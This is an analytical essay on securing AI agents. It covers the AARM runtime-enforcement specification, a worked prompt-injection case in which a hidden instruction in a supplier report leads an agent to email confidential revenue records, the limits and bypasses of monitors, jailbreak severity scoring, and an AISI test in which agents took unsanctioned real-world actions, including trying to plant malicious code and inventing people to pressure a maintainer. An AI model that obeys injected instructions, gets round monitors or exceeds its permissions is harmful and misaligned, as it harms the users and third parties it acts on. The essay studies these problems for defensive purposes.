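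All this supports Hughes's general claim that outside enforcement works better than instructions. But it doesn't test AARM, the specification he favours, because the study's monitor applies fixed logical rules and doesn't score how well an action fits the user's request.

### What AARM requires

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) describes what a runtime enforcement system must do and leaves developers to decide how to build it. Errico assumes that an attacker may already have manipulated the model and the software that runs it, so he puts the check between the agent and its tools. Vanta, a compliance software company, released the specification openly in February 2026 and gave it to CSA that April.

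There are nine requirements:

1. Pre-execution interception: the system catches every action before it takes effect, and has no mode that lets actions through unchecked.
2. Context accumulation: it keeps track of the user's original request (where available), the agent's earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read.
3. Policy evaluation with intent alignment: it compares each action with fixed rules and with this context.
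4. Authorization decisions: it can return any of five decisions.
5. Tamper-evident receipts: it signs a record of every action and what became of it.
6. Identity binding: it links the action to a person, a service account, an agent, a session and a set of permissions.
7. Semantic distance tracking: it estimates how far the agent has moved from the original request.
8. Telemetry export: it sends its records to the organisation's other security tools.
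9. Least privilege: it issues short-lived credentials that allow only the action in hand.

A product must meet the first six requirements to claim conformance. The last three are recommended, and a product that also meets them reaches the "Extended" level. The first requirement would rule out the shortcut that Adversa AI found in Claude Code.

Of the five decisions, ALLOW lets the action through and DENY blocks it. MODIFY changes the action first, for example by removing an attachment. STEP_UP holds it until a person approves, and DEFER holds it until the system has enough information to decide. A deferred action also holds up any later action that depends on its result. If a deferral is not resolved in time, the system must deny the deferred action by default.

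Errico sorts the actions that need special treatment into four classes. Forbidden actions, such as dropping the production database, are blocked whatever the user has asked for. A context-dependent deny is an action that the rules normally permit but that looks wrong given what came before, such as emailing an outsider right after the agent reads customers' personal data. A context-dependent allow is an action that the rules normally deny but that fits what the user asked for. If the user has said "clean up my test data", for example, the system may let the agent delete records or ask a person to confirm. Context-dependent defer covers cases that the system can't settle either way, such as an agent changing credentials outside the usual maintenance window when nothing in the session explains why.

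### A revenue summary that turns into a leak

Suppose Alice, who works in finance, asks an agent to summarise the quarter's revenue for the company's leaders. The agent queries the revenue database, then reads a supplier's report that contains a hidden instruction to email the underlying records to an outside address. It follows the instruction by writing the email and calling its email tool.

Under the first requirement, the monitor stops the call before any email is sent. It records that the agent is using Alice's authority, through a particular service account and session, with permission to read revenue data and send email (requirement 6). Its log (requirement 2) already contains her request, the database query and the "confidential" label on the records. If the records had no label, the monitor would have to treat them as the most sensitive kind.

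Next it checks the email against the company's rules (requirement 3). These let the agent send email, but one blocks email to outside addresses once a session has touched confidential data. Errico gives almost the same rule for personal data. The email is therefore a context-dependent deny, and the decision (requirement 4) is DENY. The monitor then writes a receipt (requirement 5) containing the tool, the recipient and text of the email, the time, the identities, the context, the matching rule, the decision and the outcome. It signs the receipt with a private key so that an investigator can later use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered it.

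At the Extended level, the security team would also see the refusal in its own tools, and the agent's email credential might have worked only for company addresses in the first place. The system would also compute the distance between the request and the action. Errico's formula is:

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

Here r₀ is the original request and aₙ is the current action. The embed function is a trained model that turns text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

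As a simplified example, let the request be (1, 0), the database query (0.8, 0.6) and the email (0.28, 0.96), though real lists are far longer. Each has length 1, so we get the cosine by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For the query, the cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the distance is 0.2. For the email, the cosine is 0.28 and the distance is 0.72, which is also the distance in a similar sample record in Errico's paper. If the company had set its threshold at 0.5, the email would trigger an alert, a deferral or a request for approval. Errico sets no universal threshold and expects each organisation to find its own by testing.

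### Four places to put the monitor

Errico describes four ways to build such a system. In the table, an SDK is a package of code that developers build into their own software, and the kernel is the core of the operating system.

| Approach | Where the check happens | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | On the network, between the agent and its tools | Each tool call and its details | Direct web requests, shell commands and local files, and the user's request unless someone passes it on |
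| SDK instrumentation | Inside the agent's own software | The user's request, the conversation, the agent's memory and sometimes its reasoning | Tools that the agent reaches through code without the check |
| Kernel monitor | In the operating system | Every file, network and process operation | What an operation means, what encrypted traffic contains and what the user asked for |
| Vendor integration | Inside the service of the company that hosts the agent | Whatever the vendor passes on | Whatever the vendor leaves out, and any action that skips the check |

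In Alice's case, a gateway would catch the email if the agent used its normal email tool, but it would miss a script the agent wrote to post the records to a website. A kernel monitor could detect that connection and block a known bad address, but it couldn't identify the revenue records in the traffic. Errico therefore rules that a kernel monitor cannot conform to AARM by itself, and recommends combining approaches. Hughes places today's hooks in the SDK group. They can observe the most, but a bug or malicious code in the agent's software can bypass them more easily than it could bypass a gateway.

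With a hosted agent, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, the customer controls neither the network nor the code, so it can check every action only through an integration from the vendor. If the vendor offers none, the customer can still add checks to any of its own tools that the agent calls.

### When to ask a person

Many agents began by having a person approve every action. Hughes thinks this alternative fails because people stop reading the requests. He cites Anthropic's data, which show that users approve 93% of permission prompts and that experienced users switch to automatic approval more than 40% of the time.

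The 93% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a careful reviewer would also approve most requests if most were harmless. We would need to know how many harmful ones got through. The move to automatic approval is stronger evidence, because then nobody reviews the requests. Errico adds that agents can take hundreds of actions a minute, and that attackers have forged approval prompts so that the user sees one action and the agent performs another.

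Under AARM, the system should ask a person to decide only when the rules and context call for human judgement. The approver must see the action's full context, and the agent waits for the decision. This should be better than asking every time, but it may still produce too many requests. If an agent takes 200 actions a minute and the system escalates 1% of them, somebody has to make two decisions a minute all day. Errico lists approval fatigue among the unsolved problems and suggests grouping similar requests.

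### Agent identity

Zero trust is the principle that a system should check every request, even one from a user or machine already inside the network. Hughes wrote about it in a June 2026 essay, "Zero Trust Was Built for a Different Kind of Trust Problem". In his essay on hooks, he favours a design that checks an agent's authority at each tool call instead of once at the edge of the system. In the AARM essay, he worries about agents that accept each other's output without checking who sent it or what the sender is allowed to do, since one agent could then use another's privileges. He therefore values a record that traces a request from the person who made it through every agent and service involved.

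Such a record would help an investigator, but it wouldn't have stopped Alice's agent. The agent was real, its account was valid and Alice had asked for the work. The instruction to leak the records came from the supplier's report, whose writer never had to log in. Security people call it the confused deputy problem when a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. Limiting the agent's permissions would reduce the damage, and the rule about outside addresses would prevent it. Chains of agents are harder still, and Errico considers keeping authority and records consistent across them an unsolved problem.

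### Fixed rules and a statistical score

Hughes judges hooks by the standard of the reference monitor, an old computer security concept. A reference monitor must check every action, the program it monitors must be unable to alter it, and its logic must be simple enough to verify. He says an AI classifier fails the last requirement because it is non-deterministic. Yet he praises AARM's semantic distance, which also relies on a trained model to produce embeddings, for making an agent's drift "measurable rather than speculative".

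A fixed embedding model normally returns the same score for the same text, so the score can be repeatable, but it measures distance in topic, which is a poor guide to harm. An email headed "Quarterly revenue summary" has the same subject whether it is addressed to the chief executive or to a thief, and its real distance from Alice's request could be far below the toy value of 0.72. A harmless step, such as renewing a login, might score high because it has nothing to do with revenue. Hughes uses a revenue leak to show how the score detects an attack, but the plain rule about confidential data and outside addresses detects that leak better.

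Hughes also makes the score sound more central than it is. It belongs to requirement 7, so a product can conform without it. He says the context log must be hash-chained, meaning each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, but Errico only recommends this. Hughes thinks the chain would expose attempts to poison an agent's memory, but it reveals only changes to old entries. If the agent reads a false statement and stores it, the log will record that and the chain will remain intact. Errico acknowledges that AARM does not fully prevent memory poisoning.

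Deferral only partly addresses uncertainty. The system must defer when a rule depends on information that the session doesn't yet contain, when two rules of equal priority conflict, or when its confidence score, if it has one, falls below a set level. Deferral doesn't help when a malicious email scores as a close match to the request, because the system then detects no uncertainty. Errico leaves open whether some attacks will always look the same as legitimate work.

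The context-dependent allow worries me more than the context-dependent deny, because a favourable reading of the context can permit an action that the rules forbid.

A safer design would let a score add restrictions but leave loosening the rules to a person or another explicit rule. Errico permits the system to either approve an action outright or request confirmation, depending on its confidence.

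### Conformance and Hughes's interests

According to AARM's website, a company that wants its product listed as conformant submits its own evidence, based on a published testing protocol, for the working group to review. The checks in Errico's paper test whether a product's functions work. For example, a tester sets a DENY rule, submits a matching action, and confirms that the action doesn't run and that a receipt appears. Passing these checks doesn't show that the product can withstand a determined attacker or that a customer has written good rules.

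According to the website, a conformant product addresses all 11 classes of attack in the threat model. But in the paper, Errico describes three of them as only partly addressed: attacks that spread between agents, leaks through logs and similar side channels, and tampering with the agent's surroundings. Buyers would learn more from outside tests that measure both how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Palumbo and colleagues reported both figures for their monitor.

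In early June 2026, the AARM registry listed five conformant products. Airia, which has since announced its conformance, calls itself one of "a very small number of platforms" that can prove conformance. Many more companies appear in the registry as "aligned", a status that requires no testing.

Hughes has a stake in AARM and runtime enforcement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* lists him as one of four co-chairs, alongside Errico. His essay on hooks also promotes a runtime security product from Zenity, his employer at the time, though he acknowledges the self-promotion. AARM's *Builder Registry* did not list Zenity among the aligned companies that June, and it is unclear whether Zenity had one of the five conformant products, but it stood to gain from demand for runtime enforcement either way. Researchers with no role in AARM also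 support enforcement outside the model, so the case for it doesn't depend on his word. His view that early conformance proves the requirements are practical deserves more caution, because he helps lead the group that approves conformance claims.

### The legal deadlines

Hughes also argued that new laws made AARM timely. He expected the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to start in August 2026, and thought AARM's approvals and receipts would help companies prove compliance. The EU has since postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Signed receipts may still be useful evidence when the duties apply, but companies have more time than he suggested. He gave June 2026 as the date for Colorado's AI Act, but companies planning around it would need to check the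 current law.

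## AI models that can hack, and who should have access to them

Runtime enforcement restrains a company's own agents but not the agents outsiders use to attack it, which became much more capable in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts the company's warning that these abilities were unprecedented. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected partners for defensive work, under a programme called Glasswing.

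### The "Vulnpocalypse"

Hughes calls what followed the "Vulnpocalypse", a word already in circulation. Mogull (2026) used it in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here* for the point where language models find unknown flaws and write attacks for them faster than people can patch them. Mogull didn't know who had coined it.

In independent tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos solved 73% of expert-level exercises that involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Resilient Cyber reported in April. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network. According to Resilient Cyber (2026), Anthropic's partners then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in one month, and their rate of discovery rose more than tenfold. In July, Resilient Cyber (2026) reported that the whole CVE catalogue was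 growing by one entry every 7.4 minutes, or about 195 a day, compared with 130 a day in 2025.

After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real and write and test a fix, which every user then has to install. Hughes cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, maintainers had by late May patched only 97 of the flaws reported to 281 open source projects. But most of those reports did not amount to a working attack, so a count of 10,000 flaws overstates the number of ways into a system. In an issue of Resilient Cyber that spring, Hughes asked for independent checks on the idea that Mythos was a master key.

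Hughes's remedy is to give defenders agents too. In June he published a case for "agentic workflows to match AI-augmented exploitation", and in July he suggested that agents could take over triage, the work of deciding which reports are real and urgent. That makes sense for a large company with thousands of reports to sort, but it helps less where sorting isn't the bottleneck. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations" that depend on old software and have too few security staff. An agent can tell a small hospital which server to patch first, but the hospital still needs someone who can take the server offline without disrupting care. Hughes also wrote in July that companies' rising AI bills pour "some cold water" on the idea of answering every AI problem with more AI.

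### US policy before the shutdown

The Trump administration came into office promising to remove barriers to AI. By the spring of 2026 one of its advisers, Kevin Hassett, was comparing the vetting of new models to the approval of new drugs. In "The Regulation Pendulum and AI's National Security Reckoning", published in Resilient Cyber on 9 May 2026, Hughes attributed much of this reversal to what Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had by then agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release.

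Hughes prefers narrow testing of this kind to broad regulation. He sees insecure software as a market failure, because competition rewards vendors for features and speed, and he doesn't expect voluntary self-regulation to correct it. But he fears that targeted tests will grow into a general compliance regime like the European Union's. His evidence on Europe is weak. He acknowledges that demographics, energy costs and fragmented markets also hold back its economy, but later calls a 41% gap in GDP with the United States "the result" of a decade of regulation. The gap opened from 2014 onwards, but the EU's AI Act came into force only in 2024.

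On 2 June the president signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to powerful models. Giving access is voluntary, and the order disclaims any intention to create a licensing system (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Venable's *New EO on AI, Innovation, and Security* (2026) describes two other main parts: new duties for federal agencies to protect critical infrastructure, and a clearinghouse to identify flaws and distribute patches. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". LaCasse reported in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that the early-access window is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

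Hughes responded the next day with "The Vulnpocalypse Won't Wait for Interagency Coordination". He thought the order was a step in the right direction but doubted that the agencies could carry it out. Its plan to recruit security staff relied on a hiring programme that had brought in ten people by late May. He also pointed out that a voluntary scheme does not cover developers who decline to take part, and called the 30-day window "a little silly". The Verizon figure supports him on the window. With a median of 43 days, more than half of the flaws would still be open at release, even if defenders learned of every flaw on the first day and had a patch for each. He conceded that a longer window would cost the labs money.

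His argument about market failure seems to support mandatory rules, but he did not call for them, warning that regulation can also create bad incentives. An article in Just Security went further, arguing that the order lays the groundwork for mandatory review and that the administration undermines it by refusing to make it binding.

### The June shutdown and Hughes's case against restriction

Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic to restrict access to its models anyway. The company had just launched Mythos 5 and a public version of it, Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to deny both to all foreign nationals, citing a possible jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards), as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount in Lawfare. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It disputed how serious the jailbreak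 was, saying that weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same results. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless.

That same month the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) compared its abilities as an agent to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On 23 June Hughes discussed the two events together in Resilient Cyber's *Cybersecurity's Friendly Fire Problem*.

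Hughes thinks restrictions on AI models work like corporate bans on new tools, which often lead staff to use the tools through personal accounts, where the security team can't see what they do. When attackers use a model on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic can watch them. In September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, banned the accounts and warned the victims. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider can watch or ban them. Banning the American model therefore pushes attackers toward models that no provider monitors, he argues, while law-abiding defenders lose their best tool. It also gives allied countries a reason not to depend on American AI.

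The government lifted the restrictions after about 18 days, but Hughes's complaint broadened. In "How America Talked Itself Into Chinese Open Source AI", published in Resilient Cyber (2026) on 8 July, he described the pressures that remained. GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much as the leading closed models. Fable 5 had come back with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it passed suspicious ones to an older model, as happened to Hughes while he was researching an article on jailbreaks. He also worried about proposals to regulate open-weight models, because an American rule would bind American developers but leave every downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 in use.

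Hughes does not treat the Chinese models as safe. Someone may have trained a model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, or tampered with the file between the laboratory and the customer. Drawing on his work on software transparency, he advises finding out where the model came from, verifying the file, controlling the model's network access and monitoring what it does.

Hughes soon had an example. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face found that guardrails stopped an American model from helping with its defence, and turned to a Chinese open model. This is only one case, but the safeguards did hinder a defender during an attack.

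Hughes overstates the loss of visibility when he writes that if the 2025 campaign had run on a private model, "We would not even know it happened." Victims keep their own network logs, and investigators uncovered state hacking long before AI companies existed. They would, however, lose the AI provider's view across all the targets at once.

His argument is also stronger against the June order than against restriction in general. The order took the models away from both defenders and attackers, whereas a staged release gives them to defenders first. Hughes had called the idea of a head start for government defenders "sound" in his essay on the executive order.

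### The case for staged access

In *The End-State Fallacy*, Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, gives a reason to want that head start. He accepts that AI may eventually audit all code and patch flaws before anyone can exploit them, but argues that the next few years will be different because AI is now scaling offence faster than defence. He proposes "Differential Defensive Cyber Acceleration", which means speeding up defence in particular. Hughes agrees that attackers are ahead and concludes that defenders need the best models quickly, whereas a supporter of staged access would add that attackers should get them later.

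Anthropic's handling of Mythos followed this plan. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, thinks it could become the norm for developers to share dangerous capabilities with defenders before attackers get them. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026), American officials similarly feared that someone could exploit weaknesses across the economy before defenders knew of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants safety tests to be mandatory before any frontier model, open or closed, is released, and stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is out. Hughes takes this point seriously, though he notes that open models also compete with Anthropic's products.

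Much of the disagreement is about how long a restriction delays attackers. If an open-weight model can already do the same damage, the delay is zero. Hughes's main evidence for near-equivalence is that GLM-5.2 came close to the leading models on coding benchmarks. He concedes that it fell behind on the longest tasks, and a 32-step attack on a network is a long task. He also cites the security company AISLE, which showed small open models the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. All eight models detected the main one. But AISLE already knew the flaws were there, and recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in millions of lines of code. On 20 August his newsletter described open-weight models as "catching up on offense", a more cautious claim than the equivalence he had asserted in June.

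Cost also affects the delay. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that far fewer people can run a leading model than can download one. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, whose work Hughes builds on, predicts that criminals will get around this by renting out unmonitored access to models, which would shorten the time that cost protects defenders.

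It is also unclear how much attackers gain from new flaws. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that they could usually break in without them, and that AI had not yet led to a surge in successful attacks. By August, AI Safety Newsletter was reporting that groups from Iran and China appeared to be using AI to scale up attacks, including on critical infrastructure. This weakens Saxe's reassurance, but to judge a restriction on access, we would also need to know which models the groups used and whether they could have switched to others.

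It is also unclear how defenders would use a head start. A month is almost no use to a company that takes a year to patch, though it would greatly help one that can patch in a week. The low number of patches by late May suggests that, under staged access, maintainers need money and staff as well as early access to the model. The money and staff would also help under Hughes's policy.

### Should jailbreaks have severity scores?

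The June shutdown turned on how serious one jailbreak was, and nobody had an agreed way to measure that. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, it proposed a scoring system modelled on CVSS, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how much the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
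- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can obtain the technique.

Hughes welcomed the idea in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). He argues that jailbreaks, like software flaws, will never go away, so organisations need to decide which ones matter. He cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, so measuring ease and discoverability is useful. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique behind the shutdown more than 99% of the time.

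Hughes worries most that people will misuse the score, as they have misused CVSS. Security teams now have three common ways to rank software flaws, and each measures something different.

| System | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe a flaw is in principle | Whether anyone exploits it, and whether the affected machine matters |
| EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System | The probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days | How much damage this would do to a particular organisation |
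| SSVC, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization | What to do about a flaw, through a decision tree with questions about exploitation, exposure and consequences | Little in principle, but the answers depend on data that is often incomplete |

For years US agencies set their patching deadlines by CVSS scores. Hughes cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing them at random, and figures showing that EPSS can achieve the same coverage with an eighth of the work. In June 2026 CISA replaced the CVSS-based deadlines with SSVC. Hughes concludes that no single score is enough, and that a jailbreak's rating must reflect what the model can reach. A prompt that makes a customer-service chatbot say something embarrassing may make an agent with access to a company's servers shut them down.

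Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) provide some support in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They applied CVSS, SSVC and two other methods to 56 attacks on language models, and the scores hardly varied between types of attack. Three language models helped with the ratings, which may explain some of the similarity.

Capability gain depends on what other models can do, which creates a problem that CVSS doesn't have. A jailbreak that scores high in June may score low in December because a new open-weight model offers the same help to anyone. That is reasonable for judging the harm of one more jailbreak, but it makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. The criterion also suits Anthropic, because if weaker models could reproduce the results that led to the shutdown, that jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, as the company had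 argued.

Hughes sees the conflict of interest and wants an independent body to own the system. His preferred candidate is OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and he discloses that he is one of its founding members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and government agencies are also represented there, so the move would reduce the labs' influence but not remove it.

### The AISI incident

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of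 discovering the problem and found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. Errors in some instructions also made the exercise appear impossible to solve by permitted means, although agents misbehaved in some correctly set-up runs too. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Martin objected to the "frenzy" over agents apparently going rogue and stressed that the problem stemmed from a safety test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler likewise cautions that the incident is not evidence about ordinary deployment.

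The rate of misbehavior certainly doesn't carry over to public use. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, but these were all on one hard hacking task, and they were not independent because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. With the classifiers on, a public user might not have been able to start the task at all. The tendency to pursue a goal by forbidden means is more likely to carry over, because classifiers screen for dangerous requests and do not shape an agent's sense of what it is allowed to do. It also matters whether the agents knew that their targets were real, because the behavior of an agent that thought they were fictional would tell us less about how it treats real people. In its report, AISI could not yet say when the agents understood that the targets were real, or how far they believed that the scenario was fictional.

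Two days after AISI disclosed the incident, Hughes published "Learning From the Frontier", about what companies that deploy agents can learn from it. AISI's own changes are a good guide for those companies. It now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access, is adding live monitoring that can block an action, and designs its tests on the assumption that an agent may exceed its instructions. Live blocking is the runtime enforcement Hughes had been recommending since the spring. His newsletter of 11 September covered another escape by a group of agents and the idea of treating agents as insider threats.

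The incident also complicates Hughes's policy on access. He wants defenders, including security vendors such as Zenity, to have "unrestricted access" to the most capable models. A defender who uses such a model for hacking tasks, without classifiers and with an internet connection, works in much the same conditions as AISI did. OpenAI already offers vetted defenders a more permissive model, and anyone can run an open-weight model without a classifier. These users may have good reasons to do without a provider's filters, but they need to limit where their agents can connect and monitor what those agents do.
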